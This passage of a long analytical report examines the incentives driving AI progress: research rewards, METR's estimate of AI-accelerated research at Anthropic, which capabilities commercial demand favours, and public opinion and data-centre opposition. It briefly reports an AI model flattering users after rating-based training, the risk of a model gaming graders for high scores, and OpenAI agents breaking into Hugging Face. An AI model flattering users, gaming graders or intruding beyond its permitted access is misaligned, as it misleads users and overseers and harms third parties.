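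Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded employees who had left by May 2024, including two whom OpenAI reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Another of the eight, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up his shares so that he could criticise the company.

The industry doesn't necessarily slow down when dissenters leave. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and built one of its strongest competitors. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to start their own AI companies, and neither gave an independent body the power to overrule investors.

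### What a forecaster should read

- The certificate of incorporation and any trust agreement identify who can remove directors, and which groups must agree before a safety body loses its power.
- The prospectus and quarterly reports give the bills due within a year, the cash available to pay them and the dates when staff can sell shares.
- OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general list changes that need advance notice. A request to weaken them before a stock listing would be an early sign of investor pressure.
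- Safety policies are most useful beside their previous versions. The important changes are often in the conditions about rivals, and in who decides whether those conditions hold.
- Outside evaluators' reports can reveal whether a company has ever delayed a model because of its policy.
- Employment contracts and whistleblowing rules set out what staff may tell outsiders, and whether they risk losing their shares by doing so.

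## Comparing these with the incentives inside AI research

AI researchers would compete even if nobody bought anything from them. They want to publish a result first, hold the record on a benchmark and have colleagues cite their papers. Many like methods that are simple and work on a wide range of problems, and some joined the field because they believe advanced AI will matter more than anything else they could work on. Access to compute is also a reward, because researchers with more chips can test ideas that others don't have the compute to try.

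### What researchers praise in a paper

Researchers rarely explain their motives, but in every paper they have to explain why the work deserves attention. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied these explanations in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, marking the values expressed in each sentence. According to the version in Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), 87% of the papers appealed to performance and 63% to novelty. Performance usually meant an average score on a standard dataset, often one used in earlier papers so that researchers could show an improvement. Very few papers presented a known method in a new field, or a criticism of earlier work, as their contribution.

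Efficiency appeared in 72% of the papers, but it referred to methods that need few resources in only 14% of those. More often, it meant fitting a bigger model onto the same chips. So researchers' own preferences create demand for amounts of compute that few universities can afford.

Stated values aren't the same as motives, since an author may mention a record only because reviewers expect one. The sample also ends in 2019. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) builds on this work. It covers several fields of computer science and uses a list of ten common values, including openness, usability and effects on society.

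Openness has become much more common in AI. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among empirical papers, the share that both offered code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The conferences' new checklists don't seem to have caused this, because only 15 of 35 trends in documentation became steeper after the checklists arrived, about what one would expect by chance. Colleagues' expectations may have mattered more. (The model checked whether papers mentioned a link to code, not whether the code worked.)

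### Who does the research

Companies took over the largest projects well before ChatGPT.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New American AI PhDs who took industry jobs | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that industry, alone or with universities, held the lead on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

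Coakley and colleagues found that industry's share of papers has clearly fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top conferences that had Big Tech funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. The number of industry papers may still have risen, because the five conferences in Coakley's study published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. But companies' share of the largest models didn't fall along with their share of papers, so they have probably become more selective about what they publish.

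Most industry papers also have academic authors, at least in natural language processing. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 28% of papers had an industry-affiliated author, but only 3% came from industry alone. Academics have their own reasons to cooperate. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that papers written jointly by companies and universities received three times as many citations on average as purely academic ones. However, a few extremely highly cited papers distort that average, and companies may choose to work with the strongest academics.

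### Two sets of rewards

| | Outside incentives | Research incentives |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | Work that a buyer will pay for, or a believable promise of it | A new result, a benchmark record, a general method |
| How soon it comes | Within months from customers, after years for many investors | Within days for a record, months for a paper, years for citations |
| Who judges | Customers, investors, officials | Reviewers and other researchers |
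| What gets published | Products, prices and test scores, but seldom the methods | Methods, and increasingly code and data |
| What happens after failure | Customers leave and funding gets harder to find | The idea rarely becomes a paper, and the researcher tries another |

The last row matters for risky ideas. A university researcher loses some months when an experiment fails, while a lab can lose billions of dollars in sales when a model fails. But a rich lab can pay for hundreds of failures as long as one idea works.

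### When customers and researchers disagree

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models could beat people on a standard reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Researchers had a reason to raise the score even though hardly any customer had a reason to pay for the improvement. But one of that year's record-setting models, Google's BERT, was helping Google Search interpret queries by the end of 2019. Chasing records can therefore produce a useful method before anyone knows how to sell it. It can also produce tricks that work on only one test, and researchers may get similar credit for both until someone tries them elsewhere.

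Customers care more about reliability than researchers do. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job and any mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent fails 18% of its jobs. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, it fails 2%. A customer who had to check every job might then check only a sample. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement adds 0.9 points. Much of the work of improving reliability is finding odd failures and fixing them one at a time, which gives a researcher little to publish. By METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, a task counts as within reach even if the model fails half the time.

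The two sets of rewards differ most on secrecy. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and Google's rivals built their businesses on it. A lab would have more to lose by publishing such a design now. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so a method that does the same work with 5% less spending is worth up to $2 billion a year. If Anthropic published the method, its rivals would save money too, and competition would force them all to pass much of the saving on to customers.

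When METR published its study of Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that they might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, because both lead to the same redactions.

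Secrecy makes a discovery more profitable, which encourages labs to look for more. But secrecy also forces other labs to use chips rediscovering what one lab already found. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, everybody can start from the latest record. Nobody knows which effect of secrecy is larger for the frontier as a whole. It depends on how quickly methods leak, and researchers who change jobs take a lot of knowledge with them.

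### Who gets the chips

A chip can't serve a customer and run an experiment at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Researchers still ended up with much more compute, because OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled. Half of the new total is about twice what researchers would have had at the end of 2024 even if they had used all of OpenAI's compute then.

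Anthropic favours research more strongly. About two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and internal use.

Most research compute goes into work that customers never see directly. Denain and Wu calculate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Customers and investors may pay for the chips, but researchers still have a lot of room to decide which ideas to try.

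A lab can't always move chips from customers to research. Some customers use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may have no control over the chips that serve them.

### AI that does AI research

A lab has both a commercial and a research incentive to make its models better at research, because it can sell a good coding agent and also use it to develop the next model.

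Anthropic's staff already use the company's AI models heavily, and in the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analyzed this increase with several economic models. All of them imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the one about code quality is easy to doubt, because agents can produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

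Asking people directly gives lower numbers. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical staff reported that AI tools made their work a median of 1.4–2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Value would rise less than speed if people used AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR thinks even the value estimates may be too high.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead of output. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that it had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

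The estimated speed-up depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The acceleration would be harder to detect from released models alone.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubles the overall pace, it must speed up the people by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

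1. Capability comes from training compute and better methods, and AI mostly speeds up the methods. If methods provide half of normal progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If they provide two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Since METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2–3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, which gives 4–9 times.
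3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore about 10 times.

The second step depends heavily on how much labour matters. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers need a speed-up of only 3.7 times if labour counts for 70% of the process instead of half, but about 21 times if it counts for 30%.

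Cotra notes that 10 is close to the figure Anthropic's employees report, about 12, but this agreement is weak support. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the employees were answering informal Slack polls, and that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people gave them little thought. One person's speed-up also doesn't translate directly into a speed-up of the whole company, since people wait for chips, training runs and each other.

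### How far to trust METR's estimate

METR's estimate of the speed-up changed with its method of analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

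The index also covers mostly tasks whose results can be checked, and progress on vaguer tasks may have sped up less. But METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR's 80% figure for AI's contribution applies to the current speed-up, and METR says other causes probably played a large role when it began in late 2025. New training methods are an obvious candidate, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in capability and faster progress afterwards. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model a year before the change at Anthropic began in October 2025, so reasoning training can't easily explain that change unless Anthropic took longer to benefit from it.

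METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic removed the details, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, which makes its judgement easier to trust, but its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

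Even with these problems, some speed-up is more likely than none, because the benchmark scores, the code and the interviews all point to one. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Investors could see this as a reason to buy, even though the threshold is a warning sign in Anthropic's safety policy.

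### Would research incentives have been enough?

AI researchers made substantial progress with few customers in the years before large commercial spending. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. The team's rewards were mostly academic, but sales to video game players had funded the development of the chips.

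By the late 2010s, progress needed much larger budgets. Alphabet spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, about as much as all non-defence US government agencies allocated to AI in 2021. DeepMind's researchers could pursue scientific prestige because Google's advertising revenue funded their work. Universities fell behind on scale, and in 2021 the average industry image-recognition model was 29 times as large as the average academic one.

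OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit so that it wouldn't have to earn a financial return. In 2019 it set up a company that could offer investors a limited profit, because it wanted to spend much more on compute and talent. Its leaders had concluded that its ambitious researchers, wealthy donors and strong belief in its mission weren't enough to pay for the chips.

Progress was fast in those years. METR's trend of a doubling every seven months starts in 2019, when language models earned almost nothing. But budgets were easier to multiply when they were small. A research group can go from spending $10,000 on a training run to spending $1 million if a donor or parent company likes the results. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion requires customers, or investors who expect there to be customers.

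Cotra's simple model allows a rough estimate of the pace on research incentives alone. Suppose that research budgets had stayed flat while chips kept giving 30% more compute per dollar each year:

1. Compute grows 1.3-fold a year, compared with fourfold at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale, that is 19% of the actual growth.
2. Research labour grows 26% a year, as the number of papers at the five leading conferences did from 2014 to 2024. With labour and compute for experiments counting equally, the inputs to better methods grow at 30% of the actual rate.
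3. If better methods provide half to two thirds of progress and training compute provides the rest, capability grows at about a quarter of the pace before AI began to speed up research.

If frontier compute had been growing only 2.2-fold a year, the fraction would be about two fifths. Measured against Anthropic's current pace, which is roughly twice as fast as before, the two fractions are an eighth and a fifth.

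The true number could be higher, because scarce chips would push researchers towards methods that need less computing power, as they have in China, and governments might have raised their budgets. It could be lower, because many of the new researchers behind the 26% annual growth probably came for industry jobs. The slowdown would take some years to develop fully, since labs would still have the chips they had already bought and some easy ideas left to try.

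It's hard to explain today's pace from these numbers without outside money. But the money would have bought much less progress without the transformer and other ideas that researchers published freely.

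## Working out which capabilities the incentives favour

Outside money also affects what AI gets better at. Economists call the study of such choices directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) describes two forces that can pull inventors in opposite directions. The price effect draws them towards what is scarce and expensive, because a substitute for it sells for more. The market-size effect draws them towards what is abundant, because more people can use the invention. The market-size effect is stronger if buyers can easily swap one thing for the other.

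Both forces favour programming. The United States has more than 1.5 million software developers, who earned a median of about $133,000 in 2024, compared with less than $50,000 for all workers.

### A choice between two capabilities

Research costs matter too. In the model that Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, uses, the reward for working on a technology is

ease of research × (past progress)^δ × profit from the next improvement

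where δ measures how much past progress in a field helps with further progress there. At zero, it doesn't help at all.

Suppose a lab can improve its models at either negotiating contracts or fixing software. Better negotiation would bring in $300 million and cost $150 million to develop, so each dollar of research earns $2. Better software repair would bring in only $200 million but cost $50 million, so each dollar earns $4. The lab chooses software, even though the market is smaller.

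Each improvement then makes the next one 10% cheaper, because the lab has already built the tools and collected the data. But good software help also becomes more plentiful, so the next improvement is worth less. The result depends on how quickly its value falls:

| Software improvements already made | Earned per dollar if value falls 20% each time | Earned per dollar if value falls 5% each time |
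|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0 | $4.0 |
| 3 | $2.8 | $4.7 |
| 6 | Just under $2.0 | $5.5 |

The lab switches to negotiation after six improvements in the middle column and never switches in the last column. Acemoglu's model has the same two outcomes, and research on both technologies continues only if δ is small enough compared with how easily one technology can replace the other. So if demand for coding agents is close to saturation, that is bad for Anthropic's investors but could push labs towards other kinds of work sooner.

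Acemoglu reviews evidence that inventors respond in this way. When American policy enlarged the market for certain vaccines, clinical trials of them became about 2.5 times as likely. When a blockade during the American Civil War cut Britain off from American cotton, British inventors patented many ways to spin Indian cotton, but not more ways to weave it.

A study of air conditioners and water heaters found that manufacturers offered more efficient models as energy prices rose, but it found no significant effect on the overall amount of technological change. Incentives may therefore redirect research more easily than they speed it up. AI differs in that labs have also been increasing their total budgets.

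### Why coding came first

Programs are unusually cheap to check, which makes them good training material:

1. Researchers take a real bug from a public project, along with tests that the human programmer's fix passed.
2. The model tries many possible fixes.
3. A computer runs the tests on each one.
4. Training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely.

When software can check the results, a lab can train a model on millions of attempts at a task because nobody has to read them. Business strategy is harder to check because a strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and luck and competitors affect the result. Lawyers can disagree about whether a brief was good even after the judge has ruled. A lab can pay experts to write marking schemes or train another model to grade the work, but experts are slow, and the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing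 the job well.

Drug research has a similar problem. Patents last for a fixed term, and it takes longer to prove that a drug prevents cancer or treats it early than to test one on patients who are already very ill. Acemoglu cites evidence that this leads companies to favour late-stage treatments.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how far AI research leans towards checkable work. They had a language model match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, mainly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get little attention even though people do most of the work on computers:

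| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Management also accounts for a lot of the country's pay, so the size of the market can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers choose tasks more for convenience than for economic value.

That may be right about public benchmarks, many of which come from universities, but a lab's private training can look quite different. Easy checking makes research cheaper. It also enlarges the market, because customers can run the tests too and can therefore trust an AI programmer sooner than an AI manager.

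### What games and advertisements paid for

Some of the most important demand for AI hardware came from people who bought it to play video games, not to run AI. To draw a scene, a computer does the same simple arithmetic on a huge number of points at once. Neural networks need much the same arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are slow at this because they handle instructions largely one after another.

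*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes the consequences. Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but they couldn't train large ones. Some companies built special parallel computers, which failed because too few people bought them. Gamers did buy graphics chips in large numbers, and in the 2000s researchers began to use those chips for neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

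Advertising paid for much of what came next. Google and Facebook hired machine-learning researchers to rank search results, posts and advertisements, and built the data centres to run their models. Google began designing its own AI chips after calculating in 2013 that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had bought many graphics chips to improve recommendations for Reels, its short videos, and ordered twice as many as it needed in case something else came up. That gave Meta chips for training language models.

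Advertising also supported many of the websites that labs use as training data. To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected pages linked from the forum Reddit, keeping only links with at least three net votes. Those votes, which Reddit used to decide what to show people, gave OpenAI an easy test of quality.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a method wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is the best idea. Capsule networks, a design for recognizing images, were meant to fix weaknesses in the standard method, such as its trouble with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips, so few researchers had a reason to pursue them.

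Chip designers have good reasons to serve methods that are already popular. Hooker reports that a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and made financial sense only if customers would need it for more than three years. This is a form of path dependence, because sales of today's models pay for chips that make the same kind of model cheaper.

The transformer benefited from being well suited to graphics chips. Earlier language models read words one after another, which left much of a chip idle, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that chips optimized for transformers will hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it.

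Researchers aren't entirely limited by existing chips, though. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop methods for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. This is more realistic for a lab that designs its own chips than for a university.

The hardware lottery's overall effect on the pace of AI is hard to estimate, because nobody knows how well the losing methods would have worked on chips made for them. In the short run, it probably speeds up progress by concentrating money and effort on methods that already work. It would slow progress later if transformers stopped improving and the alternatives were years behind.

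### Engagement, companionship and cost

Consumers and companies want different things from AI. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that only about 4% of messages on consumer accounts concerned programming, about 2% relationships and personal reflection, and less than 0.5% games and role play. Despite its small share of consumer use, coding is commercially important because businesses will pay a lot for it.

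A companion app needs a good memory, a natural voice and a consistent personality. It gains much less from a model that can work on a hard problem for a day. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, announced in 2024 that it would rely more on other companies' models, so even a popular companion app may do little to fund the development of frontier models.

Demand for engagement can also make models worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Such ratings are as plentiful as software tests, but they measure whether people liked an answer rather than whether it was right.

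Almost every customer wants lower costs. Epoch AI reports that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. Armies that need software small enough to run on a drone and Chinese labs that can't get enough chips have other reasons to want efficient models.

Efficiency and capability are closely related when a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts. If the price falls 13-fold, a customer can buy 13 attempts for the old price of one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^13, or 99%, though in practice they aren't independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The customer can run tests to find the successful attempt at a software problem, but has to guess which of 13 business strategies is good. Falling prices therefore increase the advantage that models already have on work a computer can check.

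### Replacing workers or helping them

Companies can use AI to replace workers or to help them do more. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that the incentives lean too far towards replacement. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible and can measure success. Managers like automation because they can swap a machine into an existing process without redesigning the business. But inventing new goods and services creates more value than making old ones cheaper. Brynjolfsson's example is Amazon, which changed how people buy books instead of putting robot cashiers in bookshops.

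Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, add a reason why replacing workers can be profitable even when it wastes resources. Suppose a worker earns $80,000 a year and could earn $50,000 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for $60,000. The company saves $20,000 by replacing the worker, but the worker loses $30,000, so together they are $10,000 worse off.

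They also blame AI developers. Leading companies already know how to sell automation to large businesses, and many researchers see human-level AI as the field's highest goal. If a company expects such AI within a few years, it has little reason to build tools for workers it thinks the AI will replace.

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply that automating one person's skill can help many others. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to learn the city's streets. Digital maps made that knowledge much less valuable but let almost anyone with a car do similar work.

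A version of their model with invented numbers shows when this happens. One skilled worker earns 1 unit, and two unskilled workers earn 0.4 each in other jobs. AI then takes over the skilled part of the work, and all three workers do the rest. If splitting up the job reduces output by 40% and the AI costs 20% of what is left, each worker can earn 0.96. The skilled worker loses a little, while the others more than double their income. But if all the workers are skilled to begin with, everyone is worse off.

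Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, also objects to the newer proposal's definition of pro-worker technology. Acemoglu and colleagues have doubts about tools that let less skilled people do expert work, because such tools can lower experts' pay. Gans points out that education does the same. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for governments to steer. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested.

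The evidence that AI development is too focused on replacing workers is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues call their own evidence anecdotal. In Anthropic's usage data, the share of conversations in which people hand over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in 2025 (*Anthropic Economic Index report*, 2025). But people may simply have learned that the models can handle more, and delegating a task doesn't necessarily eliminate a job.

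Capability growth depends less on whether replacement is excessive than on what replacement requires. A tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it is often wrong, because the expert catches the mistakes, but a system that replaces the expert has to work for hours without help and notice its own errors. The more customers want replacement, the more labs gain from building systems that can work reliably and independently for long periods, which they also need for automating AI research. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that score people and AI together, which would give researchers more credit for building useful assistants, but labs would still build what their customers want.

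### Does narrow demand produce narrow skill?

If money goes mainly to coding, AI could become excellent at coding and stay mediocre at everything else. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) analyses this possibility with a model of the economy in which using AI for a task produces data that makes AI better at that task.

If data from one task never helps with another, automation can stall because businesses put more and more computing into tasks that AI already does well, and the other tasks never catch up. This can happen when σ, the substitutability of tasks, is greater than 1/η, where η measures how strongly extra data improves AI. If η is 0.5, for example, the threshold for σ is 2.

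The result changes if data from each task helps with at least some others, so that a chain of related tasks connects the whole economy. Coding data might help with data analysis, and data from that might help with financial planning. Automation then eventually reaches every task, whatever the values of σ and η. Automation can still be very uneven for a long time if a few closely related tasks improve one another but little of their data helps with other tasks.

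Experiments suggest that training on code helps language models with other tasks, but not equally with all of them. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained small language models with and without code. Adding code improved scores by up to 8% on reasoning in ordinary language, up to 4% on general knowledge, and about twelvefold on coding.

Whether improvement in one skill carries over to others also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models and found that most of those that had become better at mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. It also improved at other tasks when it learned by trying problems and getting rewards for correct answers, but often got worse at them when it learned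 by copying worked solutions. The trial-and-reward method suits checkable work like coding, so the demand for coding agents may favour a kind of training that transfers relatively well.

Comparisons across fields also show broad but uneven progress. In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine sets of tasks. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics but were growing at a similar rate, while self-driving improved more slowly. The similar growth rates don't prove that skills transfer between fields, because labs also train on the other tasks directly and use more compute for everything.

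Progress in coding can help AI do other work even if learning to code doesn't improve a model's other skills. An agent that can write programs can use them to analyse accounts, search documents or run simulations. Revenue from coding also pays for chips that a lab can use to train models for any task.

Narrow demand is therefore likely to produce fairly general ability in work that people do on computers and can check. Ability is likely to be weaker in work that depends on judgement, such as the AI evaluations that METR's staff found useless, and in physical work, where millions of practice runs cost more with a robot than with a program. Labs will have more reason to pay for expert graders and robot trials when easier improvements earn less.

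## Counting public demand, opposition and law

Many Americans who use AI want it to develop more slowly. Their use brings the labs revenue, but their distrust can cause the labs to lose building sites, permits and court cases. These effects don't simply cancel out, because they act on different inputs to AI development.

### Distrust and use

Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults in a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63%, from a February survey of 5,119 adults, although 16% chose "not sure". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two polls, so the incident doesn't seem to have changed many minds about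 the pace.

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold this view. The polls give conflicting results on age. AP-NORC found more worry among adults under 30 than among those over 60, while YouGov (2026) found that adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older ones to think the pace was about right.

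General worry about AI has also stopped growing. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Meanwhile, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

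Distrust does little to reduce demand, partly because a person who gives up AI loses something useful without slowing its development, and partly because employers buy much of it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. About a quarter of US businesses used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, so the market still has room to grow.

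Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But employers want AI partly because it could lower their wage bills, and workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to learn to use AI tools.

Workers' concern for their status can encourage or discourage AI use. In 2025 Shopify's chief executive told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. Reif, Larrick and Soll, in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), found that people judge colleagues who use AI as lazier and less competent. Some workers probably hide their use for that reason, but AI labs still earn revenue from it.

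Hope that AI will improve medicine may do more to win the industry support from voters than to increase its sales. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) found that Americans were increasingly negative about AI's effect on daily life and education but divided about its effect on health care.

Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. This is awkward for the labs, because they can sell to enthusiastic customers anywhere but rely heavily on American communities to host their data centers.

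### Cancelled data centres

In August 2026, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier they had been roughly evenly split. The table's counts of affected projects come from Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

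| Who counted | Period | Projects | Planned investment | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion | Cancelled |
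| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The dollar totals are rough. Heatmap puts third-quarter cancellations at $130 billion, twice Relae's figure for the same months, and only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The trend is clearer in Relae's count of stopped projects, which rose from 7 in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later. Of those 16, local governments formally rejected 7 and blocked 4 with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other 5.

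Developers have certainly abandoned some of these projects. Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026) describes a $40–50 billion plan for 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia. Both developers dropped the plan after a court ruled that the county hadn't given enough public notice before rezoning the land. But in Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began within weeks of residents voting against it.

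A project cancelled in one county can reappear in the next and still be included in the cancellation totals. Many other cancelled projects might never have gone ahead anyway. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that most cancellations affect plans with no equipment on order and no grid connection. Over six months, their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells these forecasts to technology companies and investors, so it has an interest in showing that cruder estimates are wrong.

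One of the estimates they attack is from Sightline Climate, which expected 30–50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Sightline blamed shortages of power and equipment as well as local opposition, so even if its figure is right, local opposition accounts for only part of the delay.

Opposition can also slow a project without stopping it. Oracle planned to open a campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. Its gas turbines ran into pollution limits, regulators received about 7,155 comments, and the state refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

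### Whole states that say no

Moving is harder when a restriction covers a whole state. In July 2026 New York stopped issuing permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected projects at $10 billion. In Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), one operator said that investment would probably go to other states, and New York had never attracted the largest sites.

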